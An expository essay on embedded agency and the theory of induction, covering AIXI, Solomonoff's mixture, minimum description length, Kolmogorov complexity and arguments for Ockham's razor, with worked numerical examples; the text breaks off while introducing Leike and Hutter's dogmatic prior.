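# Self-representation and description length in theories of embedded agents

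## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

An embedded agent is made of parts of the world it reasons about and acts on. People, robots and programs running on servers are all embedded agents, because they perceive, form beliefs and act using hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it. Most of the mathematics of rational action instead describes an agent that is outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. A percept is the observation, and in reward-based models also the reward, that the agent receives at one step. Theorists call such an agent dualistic, or Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate.

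The dualistic picture has produced a clean theory of learning, in which an agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives the most weight to those with short descriptions. Researchers who study embedded agents have so far only partly worked out how much of that theory still holds when the agent, its memory and its beliefs are all physical objects in the environment.

### The player and the robot

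Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so it is in effect a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head in full, and he is unsure only which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain.

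Emmy, a robot, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no function that she can use to test different actions as inputs. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, and since she will take only one action, it is not obvious what it means to compare that action with the others.

There is also no fixed line between Emmy and the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates this with a game in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or it can do a very large computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gives off too much heat. That heat comes from the agent's thinking. It is neither an action the agent chose nor a percept it received, yet the outcome depends on it. Real hardware also interacts with its surroundings in ways that are not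 part of its intended inputs and outputs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which an evolutionary search was given the task of making an oscillator. The search turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board that included only the features that seemed relevant.

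Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store it in full detail. She cannot even store herself in full detail, because a complete self-model would be as large as she is. Because the world is larger than Emmy, it may also contain other copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs count as hers.

Finally, an embedded agent is made of ordinary parts. It can therefore study and improve itself, and the world can damage or rewrite it without any input passing through its sensors.

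### Hypotheses, priors and programs

We need a few standard terms to say precisely what Alexei can do and Emmy cannot. A bit is a 0 or a 1. A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, and it can always be written as a string of bits. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given the right program; the usual mathematical version is the universal Turing machine. Something is computable if some program produces it, given enough time and memory. Many well-defined things are not computable; for example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever halt.

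An agent that learns by probability starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds it is able to consider, and a prior, which is the probability it gives to each of them before any evidence arrives. Bayesian updating is the rule for revising those probabilities. On seeing evidence $e$, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by the probability that $h$ gave to $e$, then rescales so that everything again adds up to one:

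$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis that ruled out what happened drops to probability zero. Any hypothesis at zero stays there, however much the evidence would have favoured it, so an agent can never come to believe the truth if its prior gave the truth zero probability. An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is actually the case, including the behaviour of agents like itself.

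A Bayesian agent without a grain of truth will still predict nearly as well, in total, as the best hypothesis it has. But *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of anything it does not directly observe may be wrong. A grain of truth is a convenient assumption for Alexei, but Emmy's case is harder because the true hypothesis about her world includes Emmy.

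### AIXI

The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI lives through a fixed number of cycles, $m$. In cycle $k$ it sends out an action $a_k$, and the environment answers with a percept: an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. AIXI then discards every candidate environment that would have answered differently, plans ahead to cycle $m$, and acts again. Its only goal is the largest expected sum of rewards. The candidates are all the programs that could be generating its percepts, and the prior is a Solomonoff-style one, in which a program loses half its weight for every extra bit of length. The whole agent fits in one line:

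$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, $q$ is a program for it, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits. The condition under the last sum selects the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. The total is the weight of one complete history, which consists of the actual past and one possible future.

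The updating happens in that same sum. The percepts before cycle $k$ are already fixed, so programs that would have printed different ones add nothing to the sum. The remaining weights no longer add up to one, but the missing normalizing factor is the same for every action, so it does not change which action is best.

The square bracket contains the reward still to come. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

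Suppose AIXI has two cycles to live and two buttons, its percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, and there are only three possible programs. In the first, which is 3 bits long, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button always gives 0. In the second, which is 4 bits long, the buttons are reversed. In the third, which is 5 bits long, only the left button gives a reward in the first cycle and only the right button does in the second. The programs' weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, or 4 : 2 : 1, so pressing left first gives a reward with probability 5/7. If it does, the 4-bit program is ruled out, the other two have weights in the ratio 4 : 1, and pressing left again has an expected reward of 4/5. If it doesn't, only the 4-bit program remains, and pressing right is certain to give a reward. The expected total is 5/7 + (5/7 × 4/5) + 2/7 = 11/7. Starting with the right button gives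 an expected total of 8/7, so the agent presses left. Either button would have given it the same information here. In richer environments, AIXI will sometimes take an action for what it reveals, because it values each action on the assumption that it will use what it learns to choose later ones.

### Where the formula puts the agent

The expression $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ separates the agent from the world. Actions enter the environment program $q$ as inputs, so $q$ does not have to produce them or contain the machine that does. The maximisation can try every value of $a_k$ without accounting for what produces it. Hutter pictures two Turing machines that share a pair of tapes, one carrying actions out and the other carrying percepts back. Everything else in either machine is on "mutually inaccessible work tapes". Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, described the classical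 approach on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an agent that is just two channels, with no physical world.

The maxima over later actions also presuppose that the agent will still exist in cycle $m$, with its memory intact, and will still maximise by the same rule. An environment program can only print percepts, so it cannot interfere with any of this, and AIXI therefore cannot represent its own destruction.

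AIXI's hypotheses are all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments could contain an AIXI agent. Hutter calls AIXI an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but "embedded" here means only that the agent interacts with the environment.

Making the agent computable does not restore the grain of truth. Hutter also defines AIXI*tl*, which is limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$ and needs a computation time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. Soares points out that if a predictor of this sort considers only worlds that take at most $t$ steps per turn, and has to run a great many of them, it takes more than $t$ steps per turn itself. Any world that contains the predictor must also take more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

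MIRI grants that AIXI is an idealisation nobody was ever going to run, and agrees that a model no programmer could use can still help to explain more practical ones. Its objection is that AIXI defines rational behaviour in terms of an agent much larger than its environment, and some of a real agent's difficulties are not approximations to the difficulties of an agent like that. This seems right, because an idealisation is less useful for studying the thing it leaves out.

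### Two questions

When an agent is part of the world it models, a complete model of that world would include the agent, the model itself, the model's model of itself, and so on. The agent therefore has to leave something out or refer to itself indirectly. It also has to predict its own behaviour, which depends on the prediction.

The other question is whether short descriptions can ground beliefs about such a world. AIXI's prior is simple to state because its hypotheses are programs that print percepts, and a program has a length. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should replace these programs when the environment computes the agent. Almost no Turing machines contain a given agent, so it would be odd to test the agent against all of them. Restricting the class to worlds that do contain it requires defining what it means for a world to contain an algorithm, and Soares reports that intuitions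 about this have been hard to formalise. One also needs a measure of simplicity over the remaining worlds and a way to score the agent's predictions, which means deciding whether it should get credit for building a new sensor or for making its surroundings duller and so easier to predict. These issues don't arise in Solomonoff's original problem, where the agent is outside the environment and predicts the next bit.

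### Where the questions came from

Orseau and Ring wrote about "space-time embedded" intelligence in 2012, but their definition relies on a designer who surveys reality from outside and chooses an agent to put into it. The questions in their present form come mostly from MIRI. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in a strategy discussion in October 2013. According to the transcript (MIRI 2014), his next job was to describe open problems in "Friendly AI" (the institute's name at the time for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial) as fast as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". Rob Bensinger turned the Facebook notes on one of these problems into a series of blog posts.

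The first post, Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (23 December 2013), described the problem of naturalized induction, which is that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. The name contrasts naturalism with Cartesianism. Bensinger's wiki entry *Naturalized Induction*, from the following month, calls for a reasoning method that lets the reasoner treat itself as fully embedded in the world it reasons about. More posts followed in early 2014, including Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI who argues that a suitable course of rewards could train the agent out of its blind spots.

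Soares and Fallenstein then made naturalized induction a formal open problem in MIRI's technical agenda, and Soares's report on it came out in January 2015. They justified such abstract work by comparing it to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer could search the full tree, but without the idea of a full search it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut deserves confidence. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description of an ideal agent inside its world before anyone built a machine smarter than people.

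Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which came out online in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, gave the wider field the name embedded agency. Its chapter on world-models covered naturalized induction as one topic alongside uncertainty about logic and the problem of goals that refer to things a better theory no longer contains. The older term "naturalized induction" has stayed in use. Kosoy and Alexander Appel offered "infra-Bayesian physicalism" as a formal theory of it in late 2021, and AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) devoted a section to what naturalized induction is.

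## How description length turns observations into beliefs

AIXI's prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. This comes from an exact correspondence between codes and probabilities, which holds for any predictor, whether it is outside the world or part of it. The correspondence lets an agent compare hypotheses by counting bits and calculate in advance how much worse its predictions could be than those of the best hypothesis on its list.

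### Codes and probabilities

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, or codeword. When codewords follow one another without gaps, the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. A prefix code makes this possible because no codeword is the beginning of another. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. The first bit separates vegetables from fruit, so the carrot is 0. A second bit separates the fruits, so the apple is 10 and the orange is 11.

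Now suppose that tosses of a fair coin supply the bits. The chance that they spell out the carrot's codeword is 1/2, and for the apple and the orange it is 1/4 each. In general, a codeword of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$. No two codewords can come up at once, because neither is the beginning of the other, so these probabilities cannot add up to more than one. This is Kraft's inequality:

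$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

Probabilities can also be converted into code lengths. For any probability distribution $P$ there is a prefix code whose codeword for $x$ has $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, rounded up to a whole number. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Grünwald calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A code for a whole sequence needs rounding only once, so theorists usually ignore the rounding and allow fractional lengths. If the data come from $P$, the code built from $P$ is the shortest on average.

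This leaves open which code to use. Someone who gave each of the three objects its own letter in a three-letter alphabet would assign each a probability of 1/3. Choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior, and the agent has to do it before the data arrive, because afterwards anyone can design a code that represents the observed sequence as the single bit 1. Few strings have short descriptions under a code chosen in advance. The chance that such a code shortens a string of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, so a large reduction in length is good evidence that the data contain a regularity.

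### Stating a hypothesis and then the data

Two-part MDL describes the data $D$ by first stating a hypothesis $H$ and then encoding the data with the code that belongs to $H$. It chooses the hypothesis with the smallest total:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H), \qquad L(D \mid H) = -\log_2 P(D \mid H)$$

An elaborate hypothesis makes the first term, $L(H)$, large, and a hypothesis that fits the data badly makes the second term, $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, large. Minimising their sum is the same as maximising $2^{-L(H)}\,P(D \mid H)$, which is the numerator of Bayes's rule for an agent whose prior is $2^{-L(H)}$.

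Suppose 1,000 coin tosses produce 700 heads. Under a fair-coin model, every sequence of that length has probability $2^{-1000}$, so encoding this one takes 1,000 bits. Under a model in which the coin lands heads 70% of the time, each head takes $-\log_2 0.7 = 0.5146$ bits and each tail takes $-\log_2 0.3 = 1.7370$ bits, for a total of about 881 bits.

The receiver cannot decode those 881 bits without knowing the bias, so the description has to include it. Stating the exact number of heads, from 0 to 1,000, would take about 10 bits. That is more precision than the data support, since 1,000 tosses determine a coin's bias only to within a few hundredths. About $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ evenly spaced values are enough, and specifying one takes 5 bits. Using the nearest of them in place of 0.7 adds less than one bit to the rest of the message. As Grünwald explains, this is why a parameter in an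 efficient two-part code takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of observations.

The biased coin's total is therefore about 886 bits, which is 114 fewer than the fair coin's. Each bit saved doubles the odds, so the odds favour the biased coin by about $2^{114}$, or roughly $10^{34}$, to 1. Updating toss by toss gives the same answer. Each head multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The product over the whole sequence is about $2^{119}$, and the 5 bits for the bias divide it by 32.

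Ten tosses with seven heads show the same frequency, but assuming a biased coin shortens the description of the tosses by only 1.2 bits, while stating the bias adds 1.7 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin.

Some would not call $10^{34}$ a degree of belief. Grünwald defends the preference for short hypotheses as a sensible strategy when data are few, and denies that MDL assumes simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Jorma Rissanen, who did most to develop MDL, did not want to assume that a true distribution existed. On that view, the number only measures how much better one code did than another. It becomes a degree of belief for an agent that accepts $2^{-L(H)}$ as its prior.

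### Describing the data by predicting them

The sender can also encode the tosses without stating the bias. The sender and receiver agree on a rule that predicts each toss from the earlier ones, and each toss takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the rule gave to the actual outcome. The receiver can work out the same prediction because it has already decoded the earlier tosses. Such a code is called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential".

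Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record, so that after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses the probability of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Using only the observed frequency would give the next head a probability of zero if the first two tosses were tails, and the description would become infinitely long if a head then came up. Under Laplace's rule, the sequence head, head, tail has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and head, tail, head has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of the tosses, a property of such codes that *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) also notes.

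| Code | 10 tosses, 7 heads | 1,000 tosses, 700 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10.0 bits | 1,000.0 bits |
| Biased coin, with the bias stated | 10.5 bits | 886.3 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 10.4 bits | 886.1 bits |

Laplace's rule needs about 5 bits more than the 881 that the tosses would take if the bias were known. The extra bits come from the early predictions, which are poor because they are based on few tosses. In well-behaved families of models, two-part and prequential codes both have an overhead of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. However, *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* proves that when the source of the data is not in the family, as for an agent without a grain of truth, a prequential code that plugs in the best-fitting parameter so far can have a different overhead, while the two-part code keeps the usual one under suitable conditions.

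Prequential codes are most useful when a model has too many parameters to write down efficiently. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Alice sending Bob the labels for a set of images he already has. Bob also has the program for training a neural network, so Alice never sends the network's weights. He can retrain the same network each time he decodes another batch of labels. This takes more bits than encoding all the labels with the fully trained network would, and the paper uses the difference as a measure of the network's complexity. On two standard image collections, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between the network's performance on its training images and on new ones.

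### Programs as descriptions

The coin codes ignore order, so 700 heads followed by 300 tails would also cost 886 bits, although one short sentence describes it. A language that catches every such regularity has to be able to express any computable pattern. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of using computer programs as the descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts:

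$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) requires the programs for $U$ to form a prefix code, as is usual, so that Kraft's inequality applies. Switching to another universal machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, though the constant may be large.

Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second comes from fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and it compresses to about 7,200 bits.

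No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. A computer can, however, find better and better upper bounds on $K$ by running more programs for longer.

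A similar universality holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that some two-part codes for transformers compress any dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, up to an additive constant. The main requirement is that, for every computation, the class of networks includes one that can carry it out.

### The Solomonoff mixture

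Kolmogorov complexity keeps only the shortest program. Solomonoff's 1964 paper proposed predicting with all of them at once.

The construction begins with a list of hypotheses $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, each of which gives a probability $\mu_i(x)$ to every finite string of observations $x$. Each hypothesis also gets a positive prior weight $w(i)$, and the weights may add up to at most one. If every hypothesis has a codeword of $L(i)$ bits in a prefix code, the weights $w(i) = 2^{-L(i)}$ satisfy this by Kraft's inequality. The mixture gives each string the weighted average of its probabilities:

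$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

The agent's probability that the next bit is a 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1. Updating the weights on $x$ by Bayes' rule, then using them to average the hypotheses' predictions for the next bit, gives the same result. When the hypotheses are all the possible biases of a coin, with a uniform prior, this average is Laplace's rule.

Solomonoff's own mixture covers everything that a computer could generate. Sunehag and Hutter write it as a sum over programs:

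$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The condition $U(p) = x*$ means that the machine's output begins with $x$. Each program $p$ ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing $x$. The sum is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with $x$ if fair coin flips determine the bits of its program.

The machine is deterministic, but the sum also covers hypotheses about chance. One program for the 1,000 tosses consists of a decoder for biased coins, the 5 bits that state the bias, and the 881 bits that encode the tosses, so a two-part description is one of the programs in the sum. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem showing that summing over programs and averaging over hypotheses define the same class of predictors.

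### What the mixture guarantees

The standard measure of error is log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, so the losses add up to $-\log_2$ of that probability, which is a code length for the sequence.

The bound takes two lines. None of the terms in $\xi(x)$ is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

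$$\xi(x) \ge w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w(i)$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$ is the total loss of hypothesis $i$. The difference between them, the mixture's regret, is at most $-\log_2 w(i)$, which is the hypothesis's description length.

If a hypothesis has a 100-bit description, the mixture's total log loss will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 100 bits, however many predictions it makes. If the hypothesis is always certain and always right, the mixture can make at most 100 even-odds guesses, since each adds one bit of loss. This bound holds for every sequence, even if no hypothesis on the list is true. In this sense, a Bayesian agent without a grain of truth still predicts nearly as well, in total, as its best hypothesis.

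Because the bound limits only a total, the mixture could predict well for a million steps and then lose 50 bits at the moment that matters most. If every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, the mixture may too. Sterkenburg adds that on some sequences, the predictions of one hypothesis converge to the correct bits while the mixture's do not.

An agent has a stronger guarantee if its prior gives the true hypothesis positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if this weight is $w$, the expected sum of the mixture's squared prediction errors is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this to limit how often the mixture can be far off. If the true hypothesis is 100 bits long, the mixture's probabilities will differ from the true ones by more than 0.1 fewer than 7,000 times on average,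 however long it keeps predicting.

### One hypothesis or all of them

Christopher Wallace and David Boulton's minimum message length principle (1968) and Rissanen's original MDL (1978) both select a single hypothesis. According to Sunehag and Hutter, averaging over hypotheses gives the best predictions, while selecting one is closer to finding an explanation. With the same weights, the averaged mixture never needs more bits than the two-part code, because the mixture's probability for the data is a sum over hypotheses, which is at least as large as its largest term.

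The choice of method hardly matters when one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, as the biased coin does against the fair one after 1,000 tosses, but it can matter a great deal when many hypotheses with small weights agree about what comes next. In an example from Poland and Hutter, here with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, one hypothesis predicts ones forever, and each of the others predicts a permanent switch to zeros at a different step among the first 999. The actual data are all ones.

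At each of those steps, only one of the surviving hypotheses predicts a zero. The mixture weighs all the surviving hypotheses, so it gives the zero a small probability, starting at 1/1,000, and loses only about 10 bits in total over the 999 steps. Suppose an MDL predictor instead compares the shortest description of the data followed by a zero with the shortest description of the data followed by a one. These are always the same length because all the hypotheses are equally long, so the predictor gives 50–50 odds at every step and loses 999 bits.

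Poland and Hutter prove that the MDL predictor's total squared error is at most of the order of $1/w$, compared with $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits, that is about $2^{100}$ against 69. Both methods still converge to the truth, and the worst case is often tolerable in practice. With coin biases, for instance, the errors can be spread over such a long time that each is tiny. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* also points out a practical advantage of selecting one hypothesis, which is that computing the mixture is often infeasible. Much of machine learning also selects a single hypothesis. Poland and Hutter describe training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as an approximate search for the MDL hypothesis.

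### Lost probability and approximation

Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. They may halt, or they may run forever without printing another bit. Their weight counts towards the probability of $x$, but not towards that of $x0$ or $x1$. Suppose the programs that print $x$ have a total weight of 8/64. Programs with a weight of 3/64 go on to print a 0, programs with a weight of 4/64 go on to print a 1, and the remaining 1/64 fall silent. The predictions for the next bit are then 3/8 and 1/2, which add up to only 7/8. A function that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure, and the general condition is:

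$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x)$$

No program can identify all the silent programs, so we cannot just remove them. Keeping them also lets a computer list the whole set of programs, whereas a diagonal argument shows that it cannot list exactly those that define probabilities that sum to one. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the semimeasure framework rigorous around 1970.

Some theorists read the lost probability as the chance that the universe will end. This reading might seem to suit an embedded agent, whose percepts can stop. Sterkenburg objects that the sequence could encode such an ending explicitly, and regards semimeasures as mainly a technical necessity. Solomonoff described how to rescale the predictions to add up to one, but the rescaled mixture is harder to approximate.

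Even without rescaling, a computer can only approximate $\lambda_U(x)$. It can run all programs in parallel, a little longer in each round, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a new program $p$ prints $x$. The total rises towards $\lambda_U(x)$, but there is no general way to compute the remaining gap. The computer estimates the prediction $\lambda_U(x1)/\lambda_U(x)$ by dividing one such total by another. Because both totals can still rise, the estimate can move in either direction, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

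An agent that has to act must stop the calculation at some point. As Sterkenburg notes, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and no computable predictor succeeds on every computable pattern. An embedded agent can still have the regret bound, but only for hypotheses it has the memory and time to run. The bound's derivation used only the fact that a sum is at least as large as each of its terms, so a mixture over a short list of such hypotheses stays within $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits of every hypothesis on the list.

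## Whether brevity justifies induction

The regret bound holds for any positive weights, so it gives an agent no reason to put larger weights on shorter hypotheses. That preference, known as Ockham's razor, needs a separate argument. Some arguments for it count hypotheses, and others assume something about how the world came about. All of them raise the question of which language the agent uses to write its hypotheses.

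### Counting hypotheses

There are only $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so few hypotheses are short. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most a million hypotheses can have a probability of one in a million or more. Beyond some length, every hypothesis must therefore have a probability below one in a million. The same holds for any threshold, so any prior over infinitely many hypotheses eventually favours short ones.

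"Eventually" is a weak conclusion, because a prior could give 99% of its weight to one hypothesis that is a million bits long and still satisfy it. Hypotheses can also be ordered by something other than length. A contributor to the forum thread *Is simplicity truth indicative* suggests ranking them first by number of negations and then by number of symbols, which would be no less natural and would give different probabilities.

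*The Wrong Razor* (2026) gives a sharper version of this objection. For any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives them all positive probability is within a factor of two of a brevity prior for some prefix code. The code is built from the prior itself. Rounding the codeword lengths up to whole bits adds less than one bit to each, so every hypothesis keeps more than half of its probability. An agent can therefore present any prejudice as a preference for brevity by using a code that assigns short codewords to the hypotheses it favours.

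Learning theorists draw a stronger argument from the fact that there are few short hypotheses. Suppose that examples arrive independently from a fixed source, and that a hypothesis is wrong in at least 10% of cases. Its chance of getting 500 examples right is at most $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$. There are fewer than $2^{51}$ hypotheses of at most 50 bits, so the chance that any hypothesis this bad among them fits all 500 examples is at most about one in 30 million. An agent that finds a 50-bit hypothesis that fits them all therefore has good reason to believe that it is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases. The same calculation gives no guarantee for hypotheses of up to 100 bits, because there are so many of them that the bound on the probability exceeds 1.

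*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses guarantees of this kind in a means-ends argument: people who want success on past examples to be a reliable guide to new ones must either choose a simple class of hypotheses or accept a somewhat worse fit to get a simpler hypothesis from a complex class. But the calculation above used only the number of hypotheses, so any $2^{50}$ hypotheses chosen in advance would get the same guarantee, however long they were. For this reason, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) rejects the common idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor.

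Daniel Herrmann claimed to derive "Anti-Occam" algorithms, which favour the most complex hypotheses and are as efficient as Occam algorithms. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms that rule out the reversed version. They defend Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, not as evidence that simple hypotheses are likelier to be true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no "serious foundation" for that belief.

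### Hutter's proof

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, does argue for the stronger belief. The proof assumes that every computable universe exists and, in what Hutter calls the universal self-sampling assumption, that we are equally likely to be in the universe generated by any program of up to $L$ bits. Hutter then lets $L$ grow without limit.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything observed so far has $l$ bits. Adding more bits after its end does not change what it does, because the machine never reads them. There are about $2^{L-l}$ ways to add them, and each one counts as a separate program. A theorem of algorithmic information theory says that other programs with the same output do not add significantly more. The same count works for each possible future. If $l_n$ is the length of the shortest program that reproduces both the past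 and that future, then:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) \approx \frac{2^{L-l_n}}{2^{L-l}} = 2^{-(l_n-l)}$$

As in AIXI's prior, each extra bit in a program halves its probability. A shorter program is more probable because it leaves more bits free to vary. The assumption itself does not favour short programs, since most programs of up to $L$ bits are nearly $L$ bits long.

The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption is that all programs are equally likely, not that all universes are. If every sequence of observations were equally likely, past observations would be no evidence about future ones. Which programs have the most free bits also depends on the choice of reference machine. The proof therefore justifies giving short hypotheses more belief only if we should regard ourselves as sampled from the programs of a particular machine, and that still needs a justification.

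Under the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all outcomes are equally likely, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* illustrates this with functions whose output is yes or no. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible cases and 256 ways to label them. Once an agent has seen the labels of six cases, four functions remain possible. For each of the other two cases, two of these functions output yes and two output no.

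Hutter dismisses these theorems because nearly all the functions in such an average are white noise, which nobody needs to predict. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity provides a free lunch. This result answers the claim that the theorems make learning impossible, but it assumes that the world has the kind of structure short programs can capture. According to Sterkenburg, every computable learning method has to make some restrictive assumption of this kind, and will fail where the assumption is wrong.

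### A language with a word for the wrong hypothesis

The usual answer to worries about the choice of language is the invariance theorem, according to which switching between two universal machines $U$ and $V$ changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string $x$ by at most a constant $c$. Any program for $V$ will also run on $U$ if we put in front of it an interpreter for $V$, whose length does not depend on $x$. The same works in the other direction, so $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

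Suppose a lamp has been on every day for a year. In language A, the hypothesis "on forever" takes 20 bits. A strange hypothesis, that the lamp will go off on day 366 and then flicker in a particular irregular pattern, takes 1,000 bits because the program has to include the pattern. Language B encodes the strange hypothesis as the single bit 0, and every other program in B is a 1 followed by a program in A.

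| Hypothesis | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| On forever | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Off on day 366, then the pattern | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| Favoured hypothesis | On forever, by $2^{980}$ to 1 | The strange one, by $2^{20}$ to 1 |

Both hypotheses fit the year's data perfectly, so the data do not change these odds. The invariance theorem still holds. B can run programs written in A with one extra bit, while to run programs written in B, A needs an interpreter of about 1,000 bits, most of which encode the pattern. We could make the theorem's constant as large as we like by choosing a longer pattern.

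Sterkenburg explains that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the two complexities per bit converge, but if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything".

The damage to a predictor is limited. When the lamp stays lit on day 366, a user of B loses about 20 bits and permanently drops the strange hypothesis. Even if B had many such words, by the regret bound, the user's total loss would be at most the length of "on forever" in B.

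### An agent that never finds out

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

Take a computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The "dogmatic prior" combines the two:

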